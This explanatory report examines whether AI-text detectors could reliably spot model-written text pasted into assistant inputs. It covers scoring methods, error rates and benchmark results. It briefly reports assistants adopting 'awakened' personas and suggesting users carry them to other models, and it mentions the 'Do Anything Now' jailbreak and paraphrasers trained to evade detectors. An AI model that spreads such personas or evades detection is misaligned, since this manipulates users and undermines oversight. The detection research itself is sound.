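# How reliable are AI-text detectors on short, edited or cross-model passages in an assistant's inputs?

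## What would a detector be asked to do with an assistant's inputs?

A post-hoc detector is a program that estimates from finished text alone whether a language model wrote it. It doesn't use a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that a developer plants in a model's output for a matching program to find later, or a log, which is the developer's record of what its model produced. The detector turns the wording of a passage into a score and flags the passage as machine-written when the score is high enough. Teachers, journal editors and website moderators already use such programs, mostly on fairly long, finished documents that their authors claim as their own work.

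People type questions into AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and they also paste in code, emails, homework, and sometimes paragraphs that a language model wrote in an earlier conversation or on a competitor's website. A developer who wanted to find those paragraphs could run a detector on every incoming message. Much of the text would be the user's own writing, and the detector would have to pick out model wording in passages that may be only a few sentences long and that the user may have partly rewritten. The generator, meaning the language model that wrote a given machine text, might belong to another company.

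### How model-written text comes back

The most obvious way for AI text to enter an assistant's inputs is copying and pasting. A user continues yesterday's work by pasting the answer into a new conversation, or brings one assistant's draft to another for a second opinion. Public chat logs give some idea of how often people move text between conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) took 275,635 story requests from a later, larger release of that log and looked for earlier requests that closely resembled each one. When it found a match, the earlier request was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. These are prompts, which can be entirely the user's own writing, even after many revisions. Still, moving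 text from one conversation to the next is clearly common, at least among people who write fiction this way.

Assistants now also keep memories, which are notes about a user that the model can draw on in later conversations, and users can move these notes between companies. In March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a prompt for doing this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the prompt on 1 March in *Quoting claude.com/import-memory* and remarked that the whole import feature "is a prompt".

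Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a procedure that begins in the old assistant, where the user pastes in Anthropic's request for a list of every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned from past conversations, in one block that is easy to copy. The list should cover instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects, tools, and corrections the user has made. The old assistant then writes the block. (Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* recommends putting ChatGPT into its Thinking mode first, for a more thorough summary.) The user submits the result through a text box in Claude's settings, and Claude extracts the key information and stores it as separate memory entries. The prompt isn't specific to Claude, and 9to5Mac pointed out that it would work in any direction between assistants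 that have memory.

The block transferred this way has more than one author. Anthropic's prompt includes the request "preserve my words verbatim where possible", so one entry may be a rule exactly as the user typed it, and the next may be ChatGPT's own sentence about the user's job. A detector is unnecessary in the import box, because the box is designed to receive another assistant's notes. But the block isn't labeled as another assistant's notes if the user pastes it into an ordinary conversation, or saves it as a file and attaches it months later.

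For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, many belonging to people who believed their assistant had "awakened" as a distinct, self-aware persona. Some of them shared "seeds", prompts that a user and an assistant write and test together to produce a similar persona in someone else's conversation. Lopez said in a later comment that seeds are about a paragraph or two long. The few she tried on ChatGPT 5 worked about half the time. Users also kept "spores", longer files that define a particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Lopez found it fairly common for users to move a persona to another company's model, often at the assistant's suggestion, and some users relayed messages between two assistants by hand. Her evidence comes from public posts, with only a few full transcripts, so it shows that assistants receive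 text from other conversations in these ways but not how often.

Ready-made prompts had spread in much the same way before. Many of the jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its developer's rules) in WildChat were exact copies of texts circulating online at the time. Zhao and colleagues counted 2,337 uses of one, known as "Do Anything Now", by 531 users.

### Why a developer might want to notice it

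Starting a new conversation is the usual remedy when an old one has gone wrong. Willison wrote in September 2025 that when a model gets stuck on a bug he opens a fresh chat "to wipe that rotten context away", and that he had worried ChatGPT's memory feature would bring the bad context along. He had already had to rerun a test in which he asked ChatGPT to guess the location of a photograph of his neighbourhood, because he realised that the feature let it tell where he was from his previous chats.

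A developer can decide what its memory feature stores, or switch the feature off, but it can't control what users paste. If a user copies a paragraph containing a false claim, a bad plan or one of Lopez's personas from one conversation into the next, the reset has failed, and the developer's systems may hold no record of why. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, writing about deliberate attacks on AI agents, described the general mechanism in a line that Willison quotes: "Poisoned states generate poisoned outputs, which poison future states."

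The developer may also want to count how many conversations opened with a pasted seed. Lopez suspects that almost any model will take on one of these personas if the user tries for it, and that ChatGPT 4o was more or less the only model to do so spontaneously. To check this claim on its own model, the developer would have to separate the conversations that opened with a seed from the rest.

Much carried-over text is welcome. People import memories to avoid starting from scratch with a new assistant, which Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* described as "one major headache", and someone who pastes in a draft for correction wants help with it. Even a correct flag is therefore only information about a message, and a wrong one can do harm, depending on what the developer does with it.

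### What the inputs look like

Researchers measure messages in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads. Four tokens make roughly three English words. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected on the researchers' own website between April and August 2023. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity made public through share links, up to October 2025. The figures for these logs and for WildChat all use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

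| Chat log | Conversations | Mean user message in tokens (standard deviation) | Mean model reply in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 70 (143) | 215 |
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 | 296 (1,609) | 441 |
| WildChat, later release | 3,199,860 | 1,993 (8,800) | 520 |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 135 (1,821) | 1,115 |

The means are poor guides to a typical message. In every row the standard deviation is at least twice the mean, and in ShareChat it is thirteen times the mean, as happens when a few very long messages are mixed with many short ones. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports WildChat prompts of up to 700,000 characters; the longest were mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests and writing tasks with large pasted blocks. At the short end, Deshmukh and colleagues discarded every English prompt of fewer than twenty words before looking for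 stories, which removed 1.3 million of 3.9 million prompts, or about a third. The story prompts that remained had a median length of 114 words, and a quarter had 53 words or fewer.

WildChat probably makes inputs look longer and more literary than they usually are. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared it with Bing Copilot conversations and found that WildChat has far too many heavy users and a large amount of automated traffic, in which thousands of prompts share one template. That traffic may explain part of the jump in mean length between the two releases. By the end of the study period, 55.3% of WildChat conversations were requests to generate text, compared with 11.6% on Copilot, where almost half were simple factual lookups. ShareChat is also biased, because it contains only conversations that people chose to share.

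The length of the input also matters for detection. A complete answer that a user pastes in is often several hundred words long, which is more than most people type in a message. A seed of a paragraph or two is much shorter, and a single memory entry may be one line.

A large share of inputs consists of text that the user wants changed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer users, using a sample of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. About two-thirds of the messages in the Writing category asked ChatGPT to modify text that the user supplied, such as by editing, criticising or translating it, and a third asked for something new. Writing had fallen to 24% of all messages by the end of the period, according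 to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If the two-thirds share held, roughly one message in six came with a text to alter.

That study doesn't show who wrote the supplied text, because software sorted the messages and no researcher read them. Its "user text" could be a letter the user wrote, a colleague's memo or a draft from Gemini. Two studies of students quote individual requests. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a student asks for help improving a sentence in which basketball is "more than a game played on a hardwood floor with an orange ball". *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) includes a request to rephrase what looks like a later version of the same sentence, in which basketball "takes on a life of its own" and the ball is an "orange sphere". ChatGPT may have supplied the new phrases and the student pasted its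 answer back for another round, or the student may have made the changes alone. The first explanation is plausible because *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* reports that such requests often come in long sequences as a student refines a single passage. If it is right, the 25-word second sentence is mixed text, a passage whose wording comes partly from a person and partly from a model because one edited the other's writing.

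### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose that 100 passages reach an assistant. A model wrote 10 of them and people wrote 90, and the detector flags 17.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Human-written | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-written passages that the detector flags, in this example 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written passages that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all screened passages that are machine-written, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are machine-written, here 8 of 17, or 47%.

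More than half of the flags here are wrong, despite a false-positive rate of only 10%, because human passages outnumber machine passages nine to one and flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false positives. If a model had written 50 of the 100 passages, the same detector with the same two rates would flag 40 machine passages and 5 human ones, and its precision would be 89%. Precision therefore depends on the proportion of machine passages, so a figure from a test in which half of the samples came from machines does not carry over to a setting with a different proportion.

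A detector labels a text machine-written if its score is above a threshold that the operator sets. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer people but misses more machine text. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text above a randomly chosen human text. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

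A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless for screening. With 10 machine passages and 90 human ones, there are 900 machine-human pairs, and a detector that ranks 810 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.9. One detector could reach that score by ranking nine machine passages above every human one and the tenth below them all. With a suitable threshold, it would catch nine machine passages without a false flag. Another could reach the same score by ranking all ten machine passages above 81 of the human ones and below the other nine. It could not catch any machine passage without also flagging those nine human passages. For an assistant with many honest users, the figure to look for is therefore the TPR at a very low FPR.

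The table also puts every passage in one of two rows, which doesn't suit some real messages. A typed instruction followed by a pasted draft is one message with two origins, and a sentence of mixed origin fits neither row. Some detectors can abstain, meaning they give no verdict when a passage carries too little evidence. Abstaining prevents some wrong flags, but the rates then describe only the passages the detector judged. A third of WildChat's English prompts are under twenty words, so the share left unjudged could be large.

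### Wording and ideas

A correct flag shows that a language model produced the passage, but not which model, when or for whom. The passage may be own-model text, written by the same model that is now reading it, from a conversation the user closed an hour ago. It may also come from ChatGPT, from an email by a colleague who writes with Gemini, or from a web page the user has never discussed with any assistant. Only some of these are the carry-over between sessions that a developer would be looking for.

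Comparing a passage with stored text can identify its source when judging its wording cannot. To find versions of the same story prompt, Deshmukh and colleagues split the opening of each prompt into overlapping three-token sequences and linked two prompts when at least half of the distinct sequences in the pair appeared in both. Two of the researchers then checked 100 pairs manually and agreed with the program's result on every one. A developer could search its own past conversations this way if it had kept them and its privacy rules allowed the search. It has no such record of a competitor's conversations, so it can judge those only by their wording.

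The larger gap is between wording and ideas. Someone who works out an argument alone and has an assistant put it into good English submits their own ideas in a model's wording, as does someone who writes in Japanese and pastes in a model's translation. A detector that flags these passages is right about the wording, but the flag misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the content came from a model. The reverse happens when a user reads a model's plan and types it out from memory in a new session the next day. Every word is then the user's, so even a perfect detector will pass the text, although it contains the model's whole plan. A persona can presumably carry over in the same way if the user describes it in fresh words instead of pasting the seed.

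An imported memory can combine the two. For example, a user tells ChatGPT to keep its answers short, ChatGPT stores the instruction in its own words, and the user later pastes the stored text into Claude. ChatGPT wrote the line, but it records the user's request, so a developer who discarded it as leftover model text would discard something the user had asked for.

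## How do detectors turn a passage into a verdict?

Post-hoc detectors fall into two main families. Zero-shot detectors score a passage using the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to its words, so their developers need no labelled examples of machine writing. Trained detectors are classifiers fitted to large collections of human and machine text. The two families make different mistakes. A zero-shot detector may flag a clause of the US Constitution that a student has pasted in, while a trained detector may misjudge a kind of writing that was missing from its training examples.

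### Measuring predictability

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and repeats the step. A detector can run the same model over a finished passage and record the probability it assigns to each token in the passage, given the tokens before it. The table shows these probabilities for the sentence "The museum opens at nine tomorrow", using invented values and counting each word as one token.

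| Word | Probability | Log of probability | Rank among the model's options | Log of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | −2.30 | 1 | 0 |
| museum | 0.02 | −3.91 | 8 | 2.08 |
| opens | 0.25 | −1.39 | 1 | 0 |
| at | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| nine | 0.20 | −1.61 | 2 | 0.69 |
| tomorrow | 0.05 | −3.00 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Mean | | −2.15 | | 0.69 |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, 0.0000025. That number shrinks with every added word, so detectors average the natural logarithms instead. The result is the mean log-likelihood:

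mean log-likelihood = (1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

L is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. For the museum sentence the sum is −12.90 and the mean is −2.15. Perplexity turns the same quantity into a positive number that is easier to picture:

perplexity = exp(−mean log-likelihood) = exp(2.15) ≈ 8.6

The example sentence has a perplexity of 8.6, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.6 equally likely words at each position. If the sentence ended in "grudgingly" instead, which has a probability of 0.0005, its perplexity would rise to 18.5. One word can change the score that much only because the passage is so short. The simplest zero-shot detector flags a passage when its perplexity is below a threshold, on the theory that models tend to produce likely words while people choose words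 to suit what they mean.

Log-rank replaces each word's probability with the logarithm of its position in the model's ranked list of options. A word at the top of the list counts as 0 whether its probability was 0.9 or 0.1, and a low average suggests machine text. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared log-rank with log-likelihood on news articles and continuations of them by five models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Log-rank had an average AUROC of 0.87 and log-likelihood 0.83.

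*On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes two of the first public tools. GLTR, from 2019, sorted the tokens of a passage into four groups by how likely a language model considered them (the top 10 options, the rest of the top 100, the rest of the top 1,000, and all others) and fitted a simple formula to the four counts. An early version of the commercial detector GPTZero combined perplexity, measured with OpenAI's GPT-2, with "burstiness", the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence. It treated low burstiness as a sign of machine writing, because perplexity tends to vary less in model prose.

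Plain measures such as log-likelihood and log-rank do badly on more recent text. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that runs many detectors on the same data, reports an average AUROC of 0.48 for log-likelihood and 0.46 for log-rank across six generators on passages based on news articles. Both are slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the machine passages were, if anything, more surprising to the scoring model than the human ones. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested log-likelihood on shortened passages from three benchmarks. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the human passages, log-likelihood caught 4.75% of the machine passages, slightly fewer than the 5% that random flagging at the same rate would catch.

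### Comparing a passage with its alternatives

A passage's predictability depends on its subject as well as its writer. A recipe is easier to predict than a poem, whoever wrote it. DetectGPT tries to remove the effect of the subject by comparing a passage with slightly reworded copies. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that a model's own phrasing is near a local maximum of probability, so almost any small change makes the text less likely, whereas changing a person's phrasing can make it more or less likely.

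The procedure starts with a second model, T5, whose job is to fill gaps in text. The detector blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and T5 fills the gaps. After it has made about a hundred such copies, the detector scores the original and every copy with the model it suspects of having written the passage. It then takes the difference:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

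Here x is the passage, x′ is a reworded copy, and log p is the sum of the log-probabilities over all tokens. Suppose four copies of the museum sentence score −14.1, −15.0, −13.8 and −14.7. Their average is −14.4 and the original scored −12.9, so d, the difference, is 1.5. DetectGPT divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' scores, about 0.55 here, to get 2.7, and flags the passage if that is above the threshold.

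The copies have to be fluent. When Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random words, the method worked poorly, presumably because nonsense lowers the probability of any text, human or not. With T5 filling the gaps, DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.97 on news data, compared with 0.87 for log-rank on the same data. That test used the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and performance fell when the researchers used another model's probabilities.

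A hundred copies also means a hundred extra runs of the scoring model for every passage. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, found a way to do it in one. Their method leaves the passage as it is and asks, at each position, which other tokens the model might have put there. Because the preceding words never change, a single run supplies the probabilities for every position. The method draws 10,000 sets of alternative tokens from those probabilities and computes

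d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the average log-probability of the alternatives and σ is their standard deviation.

If the model gives the only three candidates for the next word probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average log-probability of a word drawn from them is −1.03. The most likely word scores −0.69, above that average, and the least likely scores −1.61, below it. A writer who keeps choosing the most likely word builds up a high total over a passage. Bao and colleagues found that machine passages typically score about 3 and human passages about 0.

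When the same model draws and scores the alternatives, the numerator is the passage's log-likelihood plus the model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about what comes next. A passage therefore scores high if its words are more likely than expected given the model's uncertainty. Researchers had used the two quantities separately for years with modest success, and Bao and colleagues were surprised that adding them worked so well. Their method took 233 seconds to do a job that took DetectGPT about 22 hours. For text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities they could not see, they used smaller public models as stand-ins and reached an average AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT.

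### The prompt the detector cannot see

A detector usually has a model's response but not the prompt that produced it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call the resulting difficulty the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer is unremarkable given the prompt, but without it a model assigns very low probability to a capybara studying black holes, so the passage has high perplexity and a simple detector classifies it as human writing.

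Their detector, Binoculars, estimates how surprising the passage ought to be and divides by that estimate. It uses two closely related public models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the first that its developers trained further to follow instructions. In the formulas below, a stands for the probabilities from Falcon-7B and b for those from Falcon-7B-Instruct, always given the preceding words:

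log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log b(xᵢ)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ a(v) log b(v)

score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The first line measures how unlikely the passage's tokens are, on average, under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The second takes the same measure over every possible token v at each position, weighted by the probability Falcon-7B assigns to v. The score therefore compares the tokens in the passage with those Falcon-7B would be likely to produce given the same preceding text. A person's word choices are usually less likely under Falcon-7B-Instruct than another model's, so human writing scores around 1 and machine writing scores lower. Binoculars flags anything below 0.901.

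For the capybara passage, log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, but the score was only 0.73, so the cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0. After a capybara appears in a passage about telescopes, both models spread their probability over many possible next words. This raises cross-perplexity along with log-perplexity, so dividing one by the other removes most, but not all, of the effect of the strange topic. The models process the passage without its prompt, so the first appearance of an odd word still looks like a human choice. In a long passage, the many ordinary words around it outweigh it.

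Hans and colleagues also measured the parts separately, on news articles half of which came from GPT-3.5. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.01% of human articles, perplexity from the Falcon model caught 65% of the machine-written ones, cross-perplexity caught 4%, and the ratio caught 95%. In another test, they told a Llama model to write like a pirate, like the astronomer Carl Sagan, or in a casual style. The pirate voice reduced detection most, but raised the share of missed passages by only 1%. The researchers chose the 0.901 threshold to give the highest accuracy on collections in which half of the texts were machine-written. A developer whose users mostly write their own messages would need a stricter one.

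A newer detector, EchoPrompt, deals with the missing prompt by supplying a generic one. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, put the same short introduction in front of every passage, telling the scoring model that it is a helpful assistant and that what follows is its own answer to a user's request. An instruction-tuned model scores the passage with this introduction, and the corresponding base model, which has not had the extra training, scores it without:

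score = average over tokens of [log p_instruct(xᵢ | introduction, earlier tokens) − log p_base(xᵢ | earlier tokens)]

Subtracting the base model's figure removes the predictability that any fluent English would have. In five test settings from three benchmarks, all using the Llama-3-8B pair, EchoPrompt averaged an AUROC of 0.96, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both averaged 0.90, and plain likelihood averaged 0.80. Plain likelihood did much better here than in *DetectZoo*, where it was near chance, so a zero-shot method's performance depends on the scoring model and the test passages.

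### Why famous text looks machine-written

Training a language model means adjusting it to give higher probability to the text in its training data. If a speech or a legal document appears on thousands of web pages, the model is trained on it thousands of times and learns to continue it almost word for word. A detector that flags predictable text will then flag that speech or document, even though a person wrote it.

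Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on eleven well-known or potentially memorised texts, including these six:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Machine |
| Snippet from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
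| Snippet from *Crime and Punishment* | 2.88 | 2.91 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love With You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

Both songs are by Bob Dylan. The second is unreleased and was far harder for the model to predict than the famous one. With the ratio, the detector did not falsely flag "Blowin' in the Wind", but it still falsely flagged the Constitution and the speech. Memorisation may not fully explain the result for *Cosmos*, whose log-perplexity is more than three times that of the Constitution.

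The ratio fails on memorised passages because the expected surprise doesn't fall as far, in proportion, as the surprise at the actual words. In an invented example, both models give a probability of 0.9 to the correct next word of a speech and 0.01 to each of ten others. The surprise at the correct word is 0.11. The expected surprise, averaged over every word the model might have written, is 0.56, because one time in ten it would have written a different word. The ratio is 0.19, well inside the range that counts as machine-written. A recited text matches the model's first choice more consistently than text sampled from the model's own predictions would. Fast-DetectGPT has the same weakness, because its score also rises when words are likelier than the average alternative.

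Detectors can also flag published work by authors less famous than Dylan. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book, and a detector reported 98.7% confidence that one was machine-generated. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* suggests memorisation as a possible reason and quotes the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch as saying that "language models also tend to find text from their training data unusually predictable". He adds that an unpublished draft wouldn't have this problem, though a detector could still flag it for its style.

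Many people paste published text into assistants, such as software licences, song lyrics, scripture and exam questions, and a detector may flag this text if its model has memorised it. It may also flag popular prompts such as the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, because a model trained after that text had spread online could predict it as easily as a well-known speech. Hans and colleagues point out that flagging memorised text can be useful to someone looking for plagiarism, but for a developer looking for text from an earlier session it is a false positive.

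### Learning from labelled examples

A trained detector learns from labelled examples instead of using a formula about probability. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned a good deal about language and add a final layer that outputs one number. They then fine-tune the network on passages labelled human or machine, adjusting it slightly whenever its output disagrees with the label. Because developers don't specify which features to use, the classifier may pick up real habits of model prose or an irrelevant difference between the two sets, such as topic or length.

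In 2019, OpenAI built an influential early detector to recognise the output of GPT-2. It fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but isn't designed to generate it, in sizes of 125 million and 356 million parameters. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this worked better than fine-tuning a GPT-2 model of similar size. Detectors trained on text from large versions of GPT-2 also recognised text from small versions, but the reverse worked less well.

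Mitchell and colleagues later tested these RoBERTa detectors against their own method, DetectGPT. Both did about equally well on English news, which resembled the RoBERTa detectors' training data. The RoBERTa detectors did much worse on English medical writing and failed completely on German, while DetectGPT's performance hardly changed between English and German.

Detectors are also weak against rewording, and *RADAR* (2023) describes one that is trained against a paraphrasing model, which is itself trained to evade the detector. First, a language model completes the openings of human texts to produce machine passages. The paraphraser then rewrites those passages and is rewarded when its rewrites get past the detector. Next, the detector trains on the human texts, the original machine passages and the paraphrases. Repeating the last two steps makes the paraphrases more evasive and teaches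 the detector to recognise them. The detector learns from only this one paraphraser, and people who edit model text by hand may change it in other ways.

Pangram, a commercial detector, focuses on avoiding false positives, human text wrongly flagged as AI-written. Emi and Spero (2024) describe their company's method in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They started with about 28 million human texts dated 2021 or earlier, to avoid including machine writing. For each human text used in training, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. The mirror of a three-star restaurant review, for example, is a machine-written three-star review of the same restaurant. They also removed giveaways such as an opening "Sure, here is an essay". Without these steps, the classifier could have learned to separate texts by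 topic or by stock openings instead of by how humans and machines write.

More data of this kind stopped helping at about 40,000 texts per category, because most examples were too easy to teach the classifier anything. Even with a million examples, accuracy stayed at or below 98%. Emi and Spero got further by hard-negative mining, which means searching a large collection for the cases a classifier gets wrong and training on those. Their procedure has four steps:

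1. Train a first classifier on about 360,000 human and machine texts.
2. Run it over the large pool of human texts and collect up to 10,000 false positives from each category.
3. Generate a synthetic mirror for each of these texts, and add the human texts and their mirrors to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat from step 2 until the classifier stops improving.

If the developers added only the wrongly flagged human texts in the third step, the classifier could learn to label anything similar as human. Adding each text's mirror makes it learn the differences that remain between the human and AI versions. The search for these texts needs a very large pool, because a detector that wrongly flags one human text in 5,000 would produce few examples from a small one.

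Emi and Spero set aside about four million human texts for checking, on which the false-positive rate, averaged over ten kinds of writing, fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. It fell from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles, and from 6.60% to zero on email, which they say they kept out of training. The email figure is doubtful because elsewhere in the report they put the rate on a large collection of emails from the energy company Enron at 0.8% when email was absent from training, and reached zero errors only after adding Enron emails to the training set. With 0.8% for email, the average would be 0.1%, five times the published figure. All of these figures are a vendor's measurements of its own product.

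The email result is probably the more useful guide for an assistant, because it shows how a detector performs on an unfamiliar kind of text. Reviews and books made up more than three-quarters of the 2024 pool. None of its ten categories consisted of messages typed to a chatbot, with their half-sentences, pasted code and instructions.

### What detectors use in 2026

Pangram still uses a trained classifier. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the January version as a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, adapted to classify text. Versions since 3.0 are also meant to recognise text that a person and a model produced together. Version 3.3.2 came out later in the year, according to Pangram's *Seeing in Pangram Space*, and Pangram 4 on 29 July, according to *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026). The newsletter Ahead of AI has published a tutorial for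 building a similar classifier, which scores a text from 0 to 100 and can highlight separate chunks of it.

At least one commercial detector still uses perplexity. In a 2026 comparison of three products, the research organisation Epoch AI described a May 2026 version of GPTZero as relying on perplexity and Pangram as a neural classifier that doesn't use it.

Academic researchers still publish many zero-shot detectors, mostly descendants of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and some now combine zero-shot scoring with training. In *AdaDetectGPT*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that log-probabilities alone are not the best signal, and they learn a function to apply to them. ImBD fine-tunes the scoring model on text that AI has rewritten, then computes a score much like Fast-DetectGPT's. On the news-based passages in *DetectZoo*, the average AUROC was 0.48 for log-likelihood, 0.67 for Fast-DetectGPT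 and 0.97 for ImBD. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, since the detector in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* needs 0.18 seconds per text on a single graphics card.

### Predictability, style and authorship

Zero-shot detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a particular model, with various corrections. Trained detectors measure how closely it resembles the machine examples they learned from, in word choice, punctuation, sentence structure and any other features that proved useful. Callison-Burch lists some likely cues: the word "delve", frequent em dashes, ideas grouped in threes, and questions that the writer immediately answers. He says detectors weigh such patterns across the whole piece, so a single dash doesn't determine the verdict.

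Pangram's *How does Pangram work?* calls detection "a problem of author identification" and treats a language model as one author with recognisable preferences. That is a fair description of how the classifier learns, but the verdict can't literally identify an author, because the detector receives only the text. If a museum employee types "The museum opens at nine tomorrow" and a chatbot produces the same sentence, any detector must give both the same score, and it will be wrong about one of them. Longer passages rarely match word for word, but a person can still write in a style that models share, since models learned their habits from people.

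Binoculars classifies random text as human. When Hans and colleagues tested it on strings of randomly chosen tokens, the average score was about 1.35, further toward the human end of the scale than human writing scores, because a language model would almost never produce such strings. If a user pasted in a block of access keys or file checksums, Binoculars would probably classify that as human too. Hans and colleagues therefore describe their score as an estimate of whether a similar language model could have generated the text.

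*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's content, meaning its ideas and how they connect, from its expression. A language model summarises the passage, which keeps the content and discards most of the style, and also writes a version that keeps the style and replaces the content. Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both versions, and a small classifier combines the three scores. This can help when someone has disguised a model's text by rewording it, since the summary changes less than the wording does. *Triospect* defines machine content as AI-generated in either human or machine wording, and human content in human wording as human. Its definition does not cover human content in machine wording, such as an email that a user pastes in after asking another assistant to polish it.

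## How accurate are current detectors on long, unedited text?

The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on passages of several hundred words written by a person alone or by a model from a plain request. Most messages to an assistant are harder to judge, so the error rates in this section are a best case.

### Finding text that people certainly wrote

Researchers can generate machine text themselves to measure how much of it a detector catches. To measure false positives, they need passages that no model wrote or edited, and for recent writing they usually have only the author's word for that. Most therefore use text from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models existed earlier, but few people had easy access to them.

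Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages with at least 500 characters of text contained material that a model had generated or edited. A detector that flags a recent page of this length may therefore well be right, but one that flags a page from 2019 is almost certainly wrong.

### Epoch AI's comparison of three detectors

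In July 2026, Epoch AI published a test of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, which is a trained detector like Pangram. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. A coding agent copied five passages per author from archived pages and scientific preprints dated before 2022, and checked each one against its source.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote two passages for each author. For the first, the model read the author's five passages and wrote a new one in the same style on a subject of its choice. For the second, it received only a short request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 passages of each kind. Epoch AI removed titles and headings, which could have given the detectors a clue unrelated to the prose, and ran each detector with its default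 settings.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitated blog posts missed | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Imitated fiction missed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
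| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages as AI-written. Sixteen of them were fiction, about one in ten of the human fiction passages. On AI text generated with plain prompts, only 3 of the three detectors' 891 combined verdicts were misses.

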